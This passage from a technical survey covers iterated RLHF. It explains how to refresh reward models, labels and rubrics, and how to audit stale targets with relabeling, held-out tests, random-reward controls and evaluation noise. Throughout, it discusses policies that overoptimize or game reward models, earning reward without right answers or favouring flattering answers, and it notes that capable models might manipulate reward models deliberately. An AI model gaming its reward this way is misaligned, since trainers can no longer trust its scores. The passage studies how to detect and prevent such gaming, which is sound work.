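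The 71% may overstate the improvement. Stiennon and colleagues report that the labelers in that study favored summaries copied from the source and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. Refreshing the reward model moves the policy toward what labelers choose, even when the trainer would not endorse their choices. Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected comparisons in large batches, trained and monitored their labelers, and refitted the reward model on all the data collected so far. Their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

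Roughly once a week, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons with their best policies, added them to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they showed crowdworkers answers from several checkpoints at once to keep the new data diverse.

They also ran a controlled test of whether fresher data is better. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models, and another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among early models, models whose answers an early reward model had selected, and policies from the weekly loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. This is strong evidence that refreshing the data helps for the same number of comparisons, because people judged the results and the models had 52 billion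 parameters. However, the test compared only one pair of runs and covered only helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between early answers, but on only 67% of those from the weekly loop. They conclude that agreement fell because better answers are harder to tell apart. Such a drop could also suggest that a reward model is out of date, but this one had trained on all three kinds of data, including comparisons from the weekly loop.

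### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested the choices a trainer makes between rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback, using reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they added 1,000 comparisons and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Most results are averages of eight runs, but one setting has only four.

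| Choice | Options | Result in the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to use | All so far; a sample of 1,000 from all rounds; the newest 1,000 | All so far was best, mainly at KL divergences of 50 to 200. The sample did slightly better than the newest. |
| Which reward model to use | The newest; the mean or the lowest score of all rounds' models; one model with averaged weights | With 70 million parameters, combining gave no clear gain. With 160 million, the mean and the lowest score came close to keeping all the data. |
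| Where to start the policy | The original policy; a point between the last round's start and end; the end of the last round | The original was best. The intermediate start improved steadily but stayed behind. |

Refreshing the reward model helped with every way of choosing the comparisons. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. It did so even when the reward model used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so the improvement doesn't depend on more data.

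Keeping old comparisons also gives the reward model more training data, and it requires only extra computation because people have already labeled them. The benefit of more data may be unusually large in this experiment. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Their setup was different, but if a similar threshold applies here, only the reward models trained on all the accumulated data ever reached it.

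The policy's starting point mattered most when a run had already gone wrong. Policies that continued from the last round became overoptimized, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the original policy improved every round with the same sampled comparisons. Continuing also reset the KL penalty's reference to the new starting point, so the penalty no longer pulled the policy back toward the original. Starting from an intermediate point recovered some runs but not the most overoptimized ones.

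Restarting also has a drawback, since each round has to repeat the earlier optimization and can't build on a good policy. The intermediate start did much better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest it might match or overtake restarting after more rounds.

The gains shrank from round to round and began to level off after the third, whereas Gao and colleagues' formula gives equal gains. The test isn't exact, because the best method restarts the policy each round, so distance doesn't add up as the formula assumes. But letting policies continue from where they had stopped gave worse results.

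Every method still showed some overoptimization after four rounds. Average scores partly hid it, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the reward model and the judge. In every round, as the policy moved away from its starting point, the two distributions first became more similar and then less similar.

Both studies used small models and a simulated judge, which leaves important questions open. Unlike the simulated judge, a human labeler can tire, change their mind or choose a confident answer that only appears correct. Gao and colleagues list this gap between labels and what people want as a separate source of overoptimization that simulations of this kind can't show. They also warn that their formulas may fail for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Neither study shows how many rounds of human labeling are worthwhile for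 a large model.

### Using several reward models at once

Between refreshes, a trainer can limit the damage by making the policy satisfy several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores, shown here for two invented answers:

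| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 5.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

One reward model badly overrates answer B. B still ranks first under the mean, so the policy could learn to exploit that model's error, but A ranks first under the other two rules.

The simulated judge in these experiments was the same model that Wolf and colleagues later used. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. For best-of-n selection, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, while the two cautious rules did not.

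In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance.

Disagreement among the five models reveals only errors that they don't share. If the comparisons include no overlong answers that people disliked, all five may overrate length, and every rule in the table would then reward length. An ensemble therefore makes better use of existing comparisons, but new ones are still needed.

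### Why the loop may not converge

Iterated RLHF is an example of performative prediction, because the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy generates the answers used to train the next reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error "decision-dependent", since optimization changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. At a stable point, optimizing a policy against the reward model and then refitting the reward model on that policy's answers would return the same reward model.

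A stable point is more useful here than in majority voting, where a loop can settle on a wrong answer that nothing contradicts. At a stable point, the reward model is the best available fit to human judgments of the answers its policy produces. It may still be wrong about answers the policy never produces, but those errors do no harm until the policy changes.

The convergence theorem described earlier requires small changes in the model to cause only small changes in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in the scores can greatly change the best policy. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and their scores differ by 0.01. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty,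 then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 0.0001, the value Wolf and colleagues used, the higher-scoring answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. If the next reward model reverses the difference in scores, the best policy favors the other answer by the same factor.

With β = 0.1, the better answer gets 52.5% and the other 47.5%, so the same reversal moves the policy by only 5 percentage points. A stronger penalty toward a fixed reference therefore makes the loop more stable, but the policy improves less per round. Real training stops long before the exact maximum, which also makes the policy move less when the preference reverses.

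Keeping all past comparisons should also make the loop more stable, since the newest batch is only part of the data. If all batches are the same size, however, that part shrinks from a quarter in the fourth round to only 2% after a year of weekly rounds. The reward model might then adapt too slowly when the policy finds a new way to exploit it. Four rounds are too few to show this, so a trainer running a long loop should check whether giving recent comparisons more weight improves the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's answers.

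### Updating with every batch of new labels

Updating the reward model with each small batch of labels, instead of at long intervals, can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four schedules at Google DeepMind, using a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters:

- **Offline:** collect every comparison from the starting policy, then fit one reward model and train one policy.
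- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 comparisons, retrain both models from their starting weights on all the data so far, and collect the next comparisons with the new policy.
- **Online:** adjust both models after every 64 comparisons.
- **Online with exploration:** do the same, but ask only about the pairs expected to be most informative.

All three alternatives did much better than the offline method as labels accumulated. The last method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method's performance with 200,000.

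The trainer chooses pairs with an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the trainer asks for a preference between the two answers on which the networks disagree most. If the prompt asks for the sentiment of a comment, comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would teach the reward model almost nothing because the answers mean the same thing. Comparing "positive" with "Neutral." would be more useful because they differ in meaning.

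At 20,000 labels, this method also beats the periodic schedule, which is still identical to the offline one because it has not reached its first refresh. The result doesn't show that online updating would beat more frequent retraining, such as every 2,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic retraining improves as the interval shrinks, but training new models from scratch soon becomes impractical. The tenfold saving also comes from both frequent updates and better questions, so it doesn't measure the value of frequent updates alone.

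With online updating, performance in earlier versions rose and then collapsed after a number of batches. Lowering the learning rate or returning to a saved checkpoint helped, but Asghari and colleagues got better results by adding a small constant to the training signal. The original signal for an answer is p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people prefer it to the other answer. If p is 0.7, the signals for the two answers are +0.20 and −0.20, and adding 0.05 makes them +0.25 and −0.15. Training then raises the better answer's probability more than it lowers the worse one's, which may keep probability from shifting to answers that nobody has judged.

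A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the choices and also scored the final policies. Google trained it on real human feedback, but the experiment can't detect a policy that exploits differences between the reward model's scores and human preferences. The paper's thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

Other evidence suggests a much smaller benefit when only the policy's samples are fresh. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) used the same 60,000 instructions either all at once or in three rounds, with automatic scores instead of human labels. The final length-controlled win rate was 35.9% with one round and 37.5% with three. The first of the three rounds added 13.7 points, and the next two added 3.2 and 3.4. The answers also grew considerably longer.

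### Updating without new labels

Several recent methods update the reward model on the policy's latest answers without asking anyone to judge them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. After each step, they treat the highest-scoring answer in a group as preferred to the lowest-scoring one, and update the small part of the reward model that produces the score. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0% over the same reinforcement learning method with a fixed reward model, and by 2.9% to 6.1% after correcting for length.

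In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train the reward model to predict its own average score for a prompt. They use answers that score well above that average as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, and drop the rest. The reward model's average accuracy on six tests of judging rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. After correction for length, a policy trained with it won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 51.7%.

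The accuracy result is more informative because those tests have their own correct answers. It is also small, as expected from labels that add no new information about what people want. If the reward model wrongly scores a flattering answer highest, both methods label that answer as good and increase its margin over the others. This error goes away only if training on other answers happens to correct it, as happened with some wrong majority votes.

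Huang and colleagues also add a loss term that spreads out the scores within a group, because late in training the answers become more alike and their scores become nearly equal. The added term keeps the learning signal strong, but it magnifies small differences in score whether or not they reflect quality.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy with the reward model frozen and updating the reward model with the policy frozen. This keeps the two models matched to each other, though both can still be wrong.

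*Cooper* (2025) uses an external check to update the reward model during reinforcement learning on problems with reference answers. A fixed rule picks a correct answer from the policy's samples as the good example, and another language model writes a bad example based on it. A high reward score alone therefore can't make a wrong answer a good example. The method works only where a rule can check answers, so it doesn't help with essays or advice.

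### Scoring rubrics that change with the policy

For open-ended tasks, many trainers now replace the single learned score with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge model scores one by one. A criterion goes out of date once every answer in a group meets it, because it no longer separates them. GRPO then bases the whole update on the criteria on which the answers still differ, however minor, and if there are none, the group provides no training signal.

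*RARE* (2026) replaces such exhausted criteria with new ones drawn from differences among the current answers. It then rescores those answers before training on them, and keeps the number of criteria and the maximum points fixed so that rewards stay between 0 and 1. *EvoRS* (2026) compares its method with an evolving-rubric method in which a model adds criteria after every step and the trainer filters out those that no longer separate answers.

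Answers can get equal scores because the rubric fails to separate them or because the policy has lost its variety. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer, the model that writes rubrics, on groups of varied answers that the rubric fails to separate. It leaves out groups of nearly identical answers because they are useless for updating the policy. It switches from training the policy to training the rubric writer only when equal scores persist, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

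Changing the rubric makes the reward curve hard to interpret. In one run of *HarnessRL* (2026), the average reward fell from 100.0 to 32.8 between steps 130 and 260 because the rubric had become stricter, while a separate measure of quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0. A trainer who stopped the run when the reward fell would have discarded a better model. The method therefore compares an old and a new rubric on the same stored answers, with the policy held fixed.

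Dropping a criterion also removes the penalty for violating it later. The same run restored two chemistry criteria at step 260. Testing the policy on dropped criteria, without training on them, would show whether it has started to fail them again.

These experiments don't establish whether changing rubrics are worth more than human labels. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains rubrics and policy against each other, uses fixed expert-written rubrics and another automatically updated rubric as baselines. *EvoRS* also compares fixed and changing rubrics. Neither tests periodic human labeling on the same budget. Models can write new criteria cheaply and often, but unless people review them, the criteria can drift just as a self-trained judge can.

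## Testing whether targets are stale and whether a gain is real

A trainer can measure staleness by recomputing a random sample of the targets and counting how many change. The count alone overstates staleness, because a label based on sampled answers can change even when the model has not.

### Relabeling a sample

The audit therefore needs two sets of new labels:

1. Draw a few hundred training questions at random.
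2. Relabel them with the current checkpoint, using the original prompts, sample count and decoding settings.
3. Relabel them again with the checkpoint that produced the stored labels.
4. Compare each new set with the stored labels.

Suppose a trainer does this for 400 questions under the rule from the Zaragoza example, with ten answers per question and a threshold of one half. Recomputing the labels with the current checkpoint changes 72 of them, or 18%, plus or minus about 4 points. Recomputing them with the original checkpoint changes 28, or 7%. Those 28 changes can only be sampling noise, so about 11 of the 18 points reflect a real change in the model. The margin of error on the 11 points is between 3 and 5 points, depending on how many questions had their labels change both times.

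Most of the noise comes from questions near the threshold. The table shows how often two labels from the same unchanged model disagree.

| True success rate | Chance that two labels differ |
|---|---|
| 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 46% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 80% | 1% |

Real changes also flip the labels of these questions first. If the success rate rises from 40% to 50%, the chance of a "known" label rises from 37% to 62%, but a rise from 5% to 15% brings that chance only to about 1%. Before acting on a changed label, the trainer can sample 50 more answers to that question. The change would be clear for the Zaragoza question, because a model that names the Ebro 20% of the time gets a "known" label in 3% of audits, and one that names it 70% of the time gets that label in 95%.

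The direction of the changes also matters, because noise should flip about as many labels one way as the other. If 60 of the 72 changes go from "I don't know" to "known", the stored labels are mostly suppressing answers the model could now give. As explained in the section on majority voting, errors that follow a common rule do more damage than random ones. Wilson and colleagues prove that reversing each reward at random with probability ε multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, if ε is below one half and the advantages are not divided by their standard deviation. At ε = 7%, the expected update shrinks to 86% of its original size but keeps its direction.

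The same audit works for majority votes and a judge's verdicts. For a self-distillation teacher, the trainer scores the same stored answers with the old and new teacher weights and measures the KL divergence between the two teachers' output distributions. Checking a reward model requires new human comparisons of the current policy's answers. For self-reports, a change in 18% of the labels may be tolerable, because in one experiment reports tracked current behavior when at least 70% of labels were true.

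### Comparing the reward with a held-out test

A model that has settled on a wrong majority answer gives the same label every time, so relabeling does not reveal the error. To detect it, the trainer needs a test set whose answers the model did not supply and whose questions it did not help select. Plotting accuracy on this set alongside the training reward shows whether the two rise and fall together.

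| Training reward | Held-out accuracy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The model is learning something that carries over to new questions |
| Levels off near its maximum | Flat | The model has memorized the training questions or has little left to learn from them |
| Rises, often suddenly | Falls | The model earns the reward without giving right answers |
| Falls | Falls | Training is unstable, which can happen even with an accurate reward |
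| Flat or falling | Rises | The target has become stricter, or wrong labels limit the reward a good model can earn |

A model can memorize its training problems even when every label is correct. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with reference answers and recorded when the reward first reached 99% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached that point after 302 steps, having gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached it after only 55 steps, having gained 10.8 points. Further training added at most 1.5 points for Qwen and nothing for Llama.

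The reward curve is also weak evidence of whether the labels are right. In the same study, Llama's reward on mathematics rose almost identically whether none or 90% of the labels were wrong. Reading some of the rewarded answers helps, because Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did.

A held-out set is also misleading if its questions were in the model's pre-training data, which is called contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by showing models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1-8B in 3.8%. On AIME, Qwen completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none from 2025. A trainer can run this test on any benchmark, and questions published after the model's training data was collected are preferable.

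### Random rewards

Accuracy on a clean test can still rise for reasons unrelated to the targets. One way to check is to train with rewards assigned at random. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) did this with GRPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on reference answers. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

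Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, but the limit for a probability of 0.90 is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. Random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often. Qwen often wrote code in its reasoning without running it, and the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

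Later work disputes this explanation. Wu and colleagues blame contamination, because only accurate rewards gave steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adapting to a chat format that had lowered its starting score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports memorization as the explanation, and found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B but not in the Llama and OLMo models it tested.

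In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and that Qwen could improve without it. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training broke down. They argue that random rewards do less damage to strong models because those models give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. But they tested on MATH-500, and the distilled model's base and teacher both showed contamination on it, so memorization remains a possible explanation.

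*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation. Using synthetic arithmetic problems, it compared an OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of pre-training with one from early in the next stage, which used more task-focused text. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. What a model has already learned therefore affects how much it gains from random rewards.

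*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, considers the question open. A trainer doesn't have to settle it, because a model can evidently improve even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. The useful measure is how far the gain from the real targets exceeds the average gain from several random-reward runs. One run is not enough, because gains can vary widely between runs. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, the later one gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

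The starting score should be checked with the same care. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the starting model with a good prompt, which requires no training.

### Other controls

Robert and Qader recommend four checks for self-distillation: giving the teacher extra input that contains no useful information, keeping compute equal, comparing results on older and newer benchmarks, and testing a model from outside the Qwen family. A run with frozen targets is also useful.

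**Uninformative input.** The trainer gives the teacher an unrelated solution or none. Li, Xue and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with only the teacher using thinking mode, as in the original OPSD experiments. A teacher with the full solution raised the models' average accuracy by 2.7 points, and a teacher with no solution raised it by 1.9.

The trainer can repeat the run with **frozen targets**, keeping the starting model's labels or teacher throughout. If the frozen run does as well, recomputing the targets is unnecessary. If it stays stable while the refreshed run collapses, feedback between the model and its targets probably caused the collapse. Whether updating the teacher helps can depend on what the teacher sees. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a frozen teacher with teachers updated at four rates and found that, on one mathematics task, updating stopped helping when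 the teacher saw only the final answer instead of a full reference response.

A fair comparison gives each method the same total compute, including the compute spent on relabeling. Methods trained for the same number of steps can use very different amounts of compute, as self-distillation and GRPO do.

Repeating the experiment with another model family, such as Llama or OLMo, shows whether the gain depends on something specific to Qwen's pre-training. If only one family improves, the method may still be useful for that family, but the result doesn't support a general claim.

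### Allowing for noise

AIME has 30 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points with the random seed, especially on small benchmarks. Changing the hardware moved one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. When they retested several small models trained with reinforcement learning, the gains on AIME 2024 fell within the starting model's own range of variation.

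Some researchers recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 questions, the standard deviation of its score is about 9 percentage points for one run, 3 for an average of ten and 1 for an average of 64. Five runs may be too few, since the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that the averages of two sets of five runs can differ on AIME 2025.

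Repeating the evaluation reduces only the noise from sampling answers. The 30 questions may happen to suit one method, which only more questions can correct. Training again with another seed may also produce a different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three training runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. Scores varied more across these runs than with any change the study made to the data or training recipe. A trainer should therefore repeat the training as well as the test.

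A trainer can also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right, to detect a loss of variety that average accuracy can hide. Suppose a model solves one question 50% of the time and another 10% of the time before training, then 90% and 0% of the time after. Average accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, while pass@16 falls from 91% to 50%. This check works poorly for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%.

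Reporting the best checkpoint's score also biases the result upward. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. To avoid this, a trainer can choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another. When comparing methods, the trainer should also choose from the same number of checkpoints for each.

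### Keep, refresh, filter or stop

- **Keep** the targets if the current checkpoint changes hardly more labels than the original one does, and held-out accuracy is rising.
- **Refresh** them if the difference clearly exceeds its margin of error and held-out accuracy has not fallen. In the worked example, the 11 points justify new "I don't know" labels, especially if most changes go toward "known". Save the old labels and the checkpoint that produced them.
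- **Filter** them if the changes cluster near the threshold or the wrong labels share a pattern, such as favoring long answers. Remove those examples, or relabel the borderline ones with more samples.
- **Stop** if the reward keeps rising while held-out accuracy falls in repeated tests. Return to the last good checkpoint before computing any new targets, since the current model would put its errors into them. Also stop if random rewards or an uninformed teacher give the same average gain, because the targets are then adding nothing.
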